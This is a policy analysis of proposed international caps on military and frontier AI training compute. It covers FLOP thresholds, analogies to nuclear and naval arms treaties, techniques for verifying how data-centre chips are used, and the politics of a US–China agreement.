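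- Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts who would meet regularly and be able to act quickly. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its FLOP threshold without a full vote of the parliament.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest that the experts could choose a new limit by giving models a broad set of tests. When a model reached a certain score with less compute than any earlier model had needed, the experts would lower the limit to match. This would base the limit on evidence, though the authors admit that such tests are still imprecise and would need a wide safety margin.

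American export controls on computers used a compute threshold that officials had to keep raising. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, in 1991 the government restricted exports of any "supercomputer" that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast. Officials raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million. By then engineers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no figure would have worked, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

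Those officials loosened a rule each time, which exporters wanted. An AI treaty would have to tighten its limits as algorithms improved, forbidding things that companies and armies had done legally the year before. If either the United States or China can veto a permanent change, the country that gains most from the old limit can keep it in place.

Companies also design products around numerical limits. When the United States restricted certain AI chips in 2022, NVIDIA modified its A100 and H100 chips to stay just within the rules and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The US government took about a year to prohibit those too.

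Even a treaty body with no vetoes could not keep lowering the limit forever. Scher and colleagues observe that the clusters inspectors must monitor get smaller as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon need to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible. Keep the Future Human acknowledges much the same problem with its own caps, since faster hardware would allow smaller and smaller clusters to exceed them.

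For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on better algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could plausibly track them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower protections. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted techniques, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

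Restrictions on research that makes general models more capable would be needed for a FLOP limit to last decades. They are also the most intrusive part of the draft, and one secret discovery could undo them. They would do little about military use, because engineers could still improve a specialised targeting system.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that rules for advanced AI apply to organisations rather than models, for example to organisations that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. This would deal with some of the evasions, since a developer that split up its training runs or distilled its models would still have the same budget. The proposal concerns domestic regulation of developers. In a treaty, it would cover a defence ministry that built its own large models, but could easily miss one that licensed a model and ran it on 16 chips.

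### Kilotons and tons

States have used measured proxies in arms control before. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. They wanted to hinder the development of ever larger warheads. Both countries continued to test smaller ones, which the treaty allowed.

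They then argued for years about how to interpret the measurements. Each country estimated the size of the other's explosions from their seismic waves. But rock at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carried those waves more efficiently than rock in Nevada, so an American formula based on Nevada overestimated the size of Soviet tests. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists disagreed. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site from close by. A 1990 protocol provided for such measurements, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after the two countries signed it.

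A FLOP limit would be open to the same dispute wherever inspectors had to estimate compute from outside the site. Suppose satellites show that a data centre with 100,000 H100s has been drawing full power for 300 days, and assume that it spent all that time on one training run. With 16-bit arithmetic and 20% utilisation, the run would have used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, half the limit in *A Narrow Path*. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, it would have used about 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than twice the limit. As with the nuclear tests, the two sides would probably have to let each other measure on site and agree beforehand on how to count FLOP.

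The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships by weight, shows that states will sometimes accept a limit below what they already have. The United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large ships, which the treaty listed by name. MIRI's proposed ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would similarly set a limit that many existing models exceed, although it wouldn't require anyone to delete them.

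A ship's weight changes with what it carries, so the naval negotiators defined a standard displacement, which included the crew and ammunition but not fuel. Navies still adapted to the limits. The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons and didn't restrict how many a country could build, so the major navies were soon building cruisers of almost exactly that size, and some secretly exceeded the limit. Under an AI treaty, developers could similarly build many models just below the compute threshold and improve them by every method the threshold didn't count.

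The tonnage limits applied only to vessels of war, a category negotiators could rely on because a battleship has armour and very large guns. A FLOP limit lacks this advantage. The largest ocean liners of the 1920s were exempt, even though they were heavier than any battleship the treaty allowed. The negotiators also banned preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, with a small exception for strengthening their decks.

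Drafters could combine a number with a category in the same way: "No armed force may train a model with more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP." The limit would not apply to hospitals or companies, and an army would have a clear rule to follow. The clause would still allow the target list, which needs no training, and the small vehicle-recognition program. It would also give an army a reason to have a contractor do its training. The parties would therefore need their own version of the rule on merchant ships, and a way to find out which customers' models were really for the army.

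## Could anyone check what the chips are used for?

To enforce a limit on military compute, inspectors may need to answer four questions about a data centre, each harder than the one before: whether it exists, how many AI chips it holds, whether the chips are training models or running them, and whether any of the work is military.

What inspectors need to find out depends on the treaty. Under a territorial clause, they need to know that a site exists and which country it is in. Under a clause that defines facilities by size, they also need a chip count. To enforce a cap on training compute, they need to know whether the chips are training a model, and for how long. If the treaty bans military use, they need to know whether the chips are being used for military purposes, however the treaty defines its scope.

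In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) complains that AI researchers often borrow from IAEA safeguards and arms control as if they were the same thing. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, mainly by watching for missing material. In arms control, rivals check that each is keeping to an agreed limit, such as a number of missiles. A cap on training compute resembles an arms control limit. Under a ban on military use, inspectors would have to check that the chips' use is civilian, as the IAEA does for nuclear programmes, but they couldn't rely on its main method because chips can be used for military work without going missing.

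### Does the site exist?

Researchers have tested satellite imagery, but only on a small scale. The program described earlier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten report that those four had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, so the program's performance between 3.2 and 10 megawatts is untested.

Satellite images can reveal big sites by their cooling towers. About 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A 10-megawatt AI data centre can fit into 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers beside a building of that size is suspicious. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can refuse to let them fly over.

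Electricity records are another source. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most shops and offices. Cryptocurrency mines and buildings with a lot of refrigeration also draw steady power, and American officials have identified 137 such mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which investigators could plausibly check one by one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity.

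For smaller sites, investigators would have to rely more on people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms and groups those for covert projects separately. MIRI points out that whistleblower programmes have a track record in other sensitive industries, and five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers. But a small site has fewer employees who could report it.

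### How many chips does it hold?

Counting chips is simple once inspectors are inside the building, but the obstacle is getting permission to enter. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure none are removed.

Investigators can roughly estimate a building's computing capacity from outside by looking at its power supply, if they know the type of chip, because newer models do more computing with the same electricity. Sales records help them estimate the total number of chips. Of the 4.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI hadn't traced to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Even a complete list of owners wouldn't show which building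 the chips were in.

Scher and Thiergart nevertheless recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can spread one training run over many buildings. In the timed location checks that Belfield describes, each chip would sign its answers with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably require hardware with better protection against tampering, either new chips or an extra processor beside existing ones.

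### Are they training a model or running one?

Training and inference are fairly different physically. When a developer trains a big model, thousands of chips calculate in step, exchange results, and start again, usually about once a second. The power they draw falls during each exchange. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the strain on power networks, describes training as a heavy load lasting days to months, with sudden drops towards the 20–25% that idle equipment uses. Demand from inference varies more randomly, because it depends on when customers send requests.

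Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They recorded the readings while the chip trained and ran 17 language models, and while it did 25 other things, including sitting idle. They then used a program to sort the recordings and tested it on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters, which doesn't happen during inference.

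A treaty body is more likely to get a meter on the cable into a whole building than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter. The rhythm of training drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers tracked it using a technique from sonar and searches for gravitational waves. They also cite an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari that used sensors built into the chips.

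| Where the reading comes from | Readings per second | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one chip's power cables | 10 million | 930 real recordings of five seconds each | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work |
| The chip's own sensors | 1 | Real recordings | 98.2% accuracy in identifying training |
| Meter on a whole data centre | 20 (2 would be enough) | Simulated recordings of five minutes each | At least 96% of training runs found, with 1% false alarms |

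The result for the whole data centre matters most for a treaty, but it has the weakest evidence because nobody measured a real building. The 96% figure also rests on the assumption that the operator isn't trying to hide anything. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an innocent site would set off almost three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues can reduce the rate to 0.1% by combining a whole day's readings. Their method detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger it.

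In the simulation, the main job takes 90% of the power used for AI, while small training runs continue in the background whether or not the main job is training. The method therefore tests for one dominant training run. It wouldn't be much use for checking whether an army had spent a day adapting a model on 16 chips.

The chip's own sensors have a different weakness, because the operator controls the software that reports their readings. An inspector who brings a probe doesn't have to trust that software. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters. An inspector would also probably have to stay on site to protect the equipment.

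#### Checking the operator's account

Inspectors could also ask the operator what the chips have been doing and check the answer. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of the data centre's jobs, and inspectors rerun parts of some jobs in a separate data centre that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results. The site passes if the chip-hours that inspectors haven't been able to confirm add up to too few for a prohibited training run.

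This gets harder at larger sites. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take one H100 about 700,000 hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for about 90% of them to rule out such a run. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99%.

The trusted data centre doesn't exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so inspectors could later compare the record with the operator's declarations. Another proposal would prevent training instead of detecting it. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128 and allow only a low-bandwidth connection between groups. The connection could carry text, so the chips could still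 run a model for customers, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

Chips with built-in reporting would reveal the most about how they are used. A secure processor beside each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job, without showing the contents to anyone. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about whether such hardware could ever satisfy rival states. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought such hardware was impossible.

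*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules about data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has American and Chinese co-authors, sorted the possible methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. It found that the methods vary in maturity and that any practical arrangement will need more research and testing.

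If inspectors are still in doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest switching off the chips and checking that they stay off. This is a reliable last resort against a dangerous training run, but it would be a poor one at a data centre that an army shares with hospitals, because the hospitals would lose service too.

### Is the work military?

Suppose inspectors could use all of these methods at the data centre that the hospitals and the army share. The meter readings and the chip count would be the same whether the chips were producing the hospitals' rota or the army's target list. Rerunning the army's job on their own machine would let inspectors confirm that the approved model had produced that output from that input. They would have to read the output to learn that it was a list of buildings to strike, and the army would consider it one of the most secret documents at the site.

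The UN Scientific Advisory Board explains that add-on power and network meters can't show what happens inside a computation. More advanced hardware might one day prove any property of a computation, such as that a particular model ran with a particular filter switched on. But whether a use is military depends on the content of the request and what somebody does with the answer, so it isn't a property of the computation in that sense. A model can perform the same calculation on the same satellite photograph for a flood-relief agency and for an artillery unit.

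Two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would make cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks do, but this would identify an army only if it rented chips in its own name. Microsoft began its review of the Israeli intelligence unit on its cloud only after journalists had reported on the unit, and a foreign inspector would have had fewer records than Microsoft.

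#### Could a machine read the secrets?

MIRI suggests that AI tools might classify workloads without leaking sensitive data. Two governments could examine such a tool together, seal it inside the data centre and let it output only "military" or "not military". This is still only a proposal, but it is probably the most promising way to check for military use, and current models can read well enough to make it worth trying.

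Errors would be a serious problem for any tool that tried to detect military requests. If a data centre handled 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them concerned military targets, a tool that caught 99% of the military requests and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would report 990 real cases and almost 100,000 false ones. Judging whole accounts instead of single requests would reduce the errors. But somebody would still have to investigate the flagged accounts, and so read hospital records and company secrets as well as military material.

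Even a perfectly accurate one-word answer could reveal too much. If the number of military requests suddenly doubled, a rival might conclude that an attack was coming. An army would also have to trust that a machine its rival helped design was not transmitting anything else, and armies keep classified networks precisely to avoid having to trust outsiders in this way.

Records of what a model did might be less sensitive than the text it processed. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what actions it took. Such a record could show that a model had been connected to targeting software, which would be good evidence of military use. It would not reveal military use if an officer only typed a question and read the reply.

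#### Asking people

Inspectors can ask staff directly what the chips are used for, because people know what they are working on. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres and question them, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear power plants. The proposal is meant to detect unapproved training runs, which many employees would notice. Far fewer people would know about a military use of an ordinary model, and those who did might be soldiers or cleared contractors, who could go to prison for telling a foreigner. The data centre's technicians might not know, just as Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using its model.

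Whistleblowers could deter violations of a ban, because one credible witness can show that an army has used a data centre for targeting. But they would not give an honest government a way to prove that it was complying, because no number of interviews can rule out such use.

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. They have in mind mobile devices such as drones, which inspectors can't surround with meters. When a data centre produces a target list, the hardware stays in one place and inspectors can reach it, but the work is as secret as anything a drone does.

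### Three inspections or seven

Governments have faced a similar problem with underground nuclear tests, which *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses as a warning to designers of AI agreements. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed how many times a year each could inspect the other's territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections, but the United States wanted seven.

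Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, rather than findings from seismology. Each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley notes that the sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's language, so the gap between three and seven wasn't the only obstacle.

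Daley draws three warnings from this history and from academic work on arms control. One is that the access needed to check compliance also exposes secrets. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), writing about military AI, cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who make the same point and consider it an important reason arms control is rare. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side. A missile silo is easy to recognise from a distance and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley puts AI clusters between the two, because they are large and visible but may serve researchers, companies, spies and soldiers at once.

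Better monitoring can also make spying easier. Even simple reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. A rival could store the data and analyse it years later with stronger AI, so a government deciding what to disclose has to guess what future systems will be able to infer from it.

Finally, Daley warns that politicians decide how much verification is enough. Opponents of the test ban pointed to a real but uncertain method of muffling an explosion and insisted that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters replied that the method would be difficult to use and that a cheat might be caught. Both sides made technical arguments, but the science didn't settle how much risk of cheating to accept.

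Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts inspections, and the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance. Critics at home then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can make agreement harder if it reveals more on each visit.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring equipment should reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and that country should be able to check what information left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state. Daley also wants the two countries' engineers to test equipment together before negotiating positions become fixed. The Group of Scientific Experts, whose work contributed to the verification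 system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, is a precedent, but it took two decades. Detection must also be fast once an agreement is in place, because a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning.

The agreement Daley has in mind would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Filterability makes sense for that purpose, because a government could prove that a run stayed below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP without revealing what the model was for. Under a ban on military use, inspectors would need to know what the model was for, so engineers couldn't filter out that information, even though it is what the army wants to hide.

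The negotiators of 1963 still managed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which countries could monitor largely from a distance. They left underground tests, the hardest to monitor, for later. Panda argues that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and recommends doing the technical work early even when an agreement looks unlikely.

### Limit development or dangerous uses?

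Inspectors can check training more easily than use, but Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, argued in 2026 that treaties should limit the uses of AI rather than its development. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir thinks governments have lost the power to pause AI because they now connect it with survival and military advantage. Each would have to slow down without knowing whether its rivals had done the same. Within a year of Washington restricting chip exports, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing advanced chips for Huawei. Amir therefore wants governments to concentrate on the most dangerous uses, starting with a rule that a human must authorise any lethal force and have enough time and information to decide. Amir also wants direct lines of communication for crises in which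 an automated system raises an alarm.

Amir argues that limits on military use don't depend on trust, because each country benefits from observing them whatever its rivals do. A military whose weapons can escalate a conflict without permission endangers itself first. Amir is responding to the objection that if rivals can't verify a pause, they can't verify restraint in use either.

That answer is convincing for the crisis lines, because a government loses little by answering the telephone and nobody needs to inspect a data centre to find out whether it did. It is also convincing for a rule against weapons that their own commanders can't control. Amir is less convincing about the difficulty of checking development. Inspectors can count chips and, if the early results hold up in real buildings, detect large training runs, even though they can't examine a model as they would a set of centrifuges.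 Export controls also appear to restrict China's supply, since Huawei's output is still far behind NVIDIA's, although SMIC's chips show that the controls have gaps.

Even if limits on development were easy to verify, they would leave existing models in use, so they would do little for someone mainly concerned with how armies choose targets.

Amir's reasoning is weakest for uses that give an army an advantage. At the American pace in Iran of roughly 1,000 targets a day, a single team reviewing them one at a time around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each. An army that spent an hour on each target would need many more officers or would strike far more slowly, so it would have a reason to cut the time if it suspected the enemy was doing so. Neither side could tell from power meters or chip counts how long the other's officers had spent on each decision.

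## Have governments accepted limits on military AI, and would they accept these?

No government has accepted a treaty limit on the compute its armed forces may use. States have made some non-binding promises about human control and adopted a few binding AI laws that exclude defence. A cap on very large training runs probably has better prospects than a ban on military use because rivals could accept it as protection against a shared danger, although it would still require the leading country to stop while it is ahead.

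The laws of war limit how armies use AI, since they apply whatever the software. An officer who approves a model's target list must still distinguish soldiers from civilians. But those laws restrict how armies fight, not how many chips they own or how large a model they train.

### Laws that leave defence out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed AI law that binds several states. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, the provider of a system with both military and civilian uses must comply, but an army can use that system for defence without following the Act's rules. In the shared data centre, the developer would have duties because of the hospitals, but the Act would not cover the afternoon's target list.

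The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, but the threshold doesn't cap training compute.

The recitals justify the exclusion partly on the grounds that international law is a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Yet the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and also admits countries outside Europe, excludes defence too. Under its Article 3, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope". The drafters had little choice, because the Council of Europe's founding statute already excluded defence from its work.

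Parties to the convention don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law. A civilian spy agency could rely on this exception even if its work didn't count as defence. The convention sets no limit on compute.

The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI, but they don't bind states or limit compute. In December 2024 it affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. A follow-up resolution in 2025 provided for informal discussions. Separate resolutions on autonomous weapons don't limit compute either, and have also led mainly to consultations.

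### What Trump and Xi agreed

China and the United States went a little further in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months. The promise is narrow, and both sides probably gave up little by making it, because neither had an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war.

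Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The only detailed account comes from the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it on television the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

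A rule for "any military decisions" would cover the choice of a single building to strike, but a rule for launching a "major military operation" might be satisfied once a president had ordered the war, even if software then chose every target.

Neither government has published a text. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two governments issued no joint statement on AI and didn't explain how anyone would enforce the commitment. Trump told reporters that the two countries would "do some joint guardrails". China's published accounts are vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation to keep AI under human control but doesn't mention armies. A longer Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds only that Trump suggested closer cooperation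 on super intelligence, farm products and energy.

The two leaders did join Russia in a written declaration on the same day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text, which promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and does not mention AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) calls the declaration symbolic and notes that it came with no arms-control commitments.

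The understanding on military AI is therefore a political promise that one side has described orally. Its most important word, "involved", is undefined. It covers both an officer who spends an hour checking each target and one who approves a list of 1,000 with a single click. The American campaign in Iran would probably have complied as long as a person approved the strikes. The understanding most resembles a listed-use clause with a single item, and the parties could give that item almost any meaning.

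Bessent didn't mention compute when he described the understanding, but it came up in the same interview as something the United States withholds from China. NVIDIA's H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese customers could buy under licence, and earlier that week the Commerce Department had moved to restrict their access to chips in data centres abroad. Neither rule restricts the American armed forces, nor did earlier export controls.

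In September the two governments had also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The channel resembles the crisis lines that Amir recommends, although the sentences announcing it don't define an incident or mention armed forces.

### The accord that omits weapons

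In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a November commentary in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, Mahmood (2026) complained that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, ignored weapons. By Mahmood's account, the accord proposes internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits, so that someone monitors models continuously during training and deployment. It addresses cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.

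Mahmood objects that the accord doesn't regulate autonomous weapons, AI-guided drones or AI agents that could start cyberattacks, and that nothing in it legally compels the signatories to act. This is a fair account of what is missing, but the accord seems to be an arrangement with AI companies rather than a treaty between states. Mahmood warns that it could become a cover for laboratories that want to cut their spending, and says American policy hawks still hope for an accord with China. A voluntary code for companies would be an odd place to restrict what armies do. Mahmood's summary also doesn't mention a limit on compute.

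### Why a government might refuse

Military AI is useful, and governments at war have the most reason to keep it. Mahmood reports that Ukrainian drones that used AI recently damaged three data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex. Ukraine would hardly give up such weapons during a war, and Russia would be very unlikely to believe a promise to do so.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue against any agreement. Their article comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that any great power needs independent, cutting-edge AI for its economy as well as for war. They also point to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and ask why adversaries would want meaningful rules on models like that.

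Dodge and Hochberg's main argument is that China would cheat, and they believe it favours AI arms control for that reason. They argue that American courts and institutions would make the United States obey a treaty, while Communist Party officials would make sure that China didn't. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and didn't punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. A country that obeys also learns less about the forbidden weapons than one that cheats. This disadvantage would be especially large under the MIRI draft, because its ban on research would leave an honest government less able to guess what a dishonest one was building.

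On verification, they observe that one model can produce a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design in the same day, with nothing for an inspector to see. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of them.) This example resembles that of the shared data centre, and it is a strong objection to a ban on military use.

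Dodge and Hochberg's argument is weaker against a cap on training. They claim that computing time can't be inspected or capped, yet they want the United States and its allies to deny chips, cloud access and manufacturing tools to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Governments that could track chips well enough to do that could also use the records to check compliance with a treaty. Their evidence of leaks, such as a Singapore case over servers allegedly sold under a false destination, counts against both policies. The one advantage of unilateral controls is that they don't need China's consent. But they can't stop an American company from training a dangerous system, and Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as possible.

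#### Unequal starting positions

Arms control is easier between equals. Mahmood argues that every bilateral treaty on strategic arms was either between countries already at parity or locked in a disadvantage for a country that had concluded it couldn't win. The Soviet-American agreements generally set the same ceilings for both sides. Mahmood estimates that American AI laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

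The Washington Naval Treaty fits Mahmood's second case. Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, then 12 years later gave notice of withdrawal. That suggests an unequal deal is possible but may last only until the weaker party thinks it can do better.

The same limit can also affect countries differently. Under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the United States, which has most of the world's compute, would have far more chips than China that it couldn't use for large training runs. China would have to accept staying behind. Dodge and Hochberg think a slowdown would favour China, because it would hold back the United States while China tried to speed up.

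Each side therefore has a reason to wait. Mahmood reports that some American policymakers want to extend the US lead to as much as two years before negotiating, so that China would accept a poor deal for fear of a worse one later. China could also wait until its own chips improve. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own supply. India gained nuclear trade by opening some of its reactors to inspection, and the United States could similarly offer China chips in return for inspections. If Bessent is right, China may value that offer less than its shortage of compute suggests, unless the chips were better than the H200.

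Secrecy makes the inequality harder to settle. A journalist could hardly sue to obtain the Chinese army's AI contracts, as Biddle did for the Pentagon's. American negotiators would fear giving up a real advantage for a promise they couldn't check. Chinese negotiators would have reason to fear that inspections would show the United States weaknesses it didn't yet know about.

### Why it might agree

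A government that is frightened enough may accept terms it would normally refuse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that states accepted IAEA inspections, which were more intrusive than anything before them, because they thought the danger of nuclear war was unacceptable. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

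There are some signs of similar fear about AI. Mahmood notes that the heads of several leading American laboratories called for slower development in September, and that China's spy chief has warned of a serious threat to Communist Party rule. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Both leaders can want humans to stay in control without agreeing that development has to stop.

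MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares an agreement on superintelligence to a wartime alliance between enemies. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. MIRI uses the comparison to explain why rivals would bear heavy costs. At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40% of America's annual economic output, and MIRI expects a halt to AI development to cost much less.

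MIRI prefers this comparison to one with nuclear non-proliferation, which tries to keep an existing technology from spreading rather than stop anyone from creating it. It also expects that some governments and companies would find the rewards too tempting for deterrence to succeed, so the others would have to make the work impossible. MIRI finds it plausible that either the United States or China would be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other would have enough doubt to hesitate.

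That condition is hard to meet. MIRI accepts that critics could call the threat unclear, not really external, or impossible to defeat, and replies that it will become clearer with time. But unlike the wartime allies, who could see an enemy army, governments might not see convincing evidence about superintelligence until it was too late to act.

The history also offers little support for a ban on military use. Wartime allies built more weapons, and many expected to need them against each other later. The Chinese civil war, for example, resumed after Japan's defeat. A coalition against superintelligence could similarly agree to stop training larger models while each member kept its targeting systems, partly to enforce the halt and partly because it still distrusted the others.

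#### Which legal form?

International lawyers have also begun to respond. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the companies' warnings call for urgent international legal efforts. Martin and Kelly (2026) contend in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, the objection that AI is uncontrollable is much weaker. But a foreign army would be much harder to audit than a company, because it can refuse to show what it did with a model.

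A treaty could also begin with few obligations. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but did not require them to cut emissions. The Montreal Protocol added cuts two years later. Finke wants to reverse that order for AI because the technology moves much faster than ozone depletion. Limits on training would start at once, and the parties would work out later when to relax them.

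For military use, the original order may be more realistic. Trump and Xi could put their understanding into writing, perhaps when they meet again in Miami in mid-December, and leave officials to define "involved" and "major" in a later protocol. This would be easy to accept because it would require so little. But the strongest states might then define those words themselves, as they did with "peaceful" in space. The next president can also drop a political declaration, while a formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate.

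### Leaving the treaty

Governments are more likely to sign a treaty they can leave, but the other parties can then rely on it less. Finke examined a hypothetical cap on training compute that included NATO's members and China, and assumed that the parties couldn't switch off each other's chips. In that case, countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

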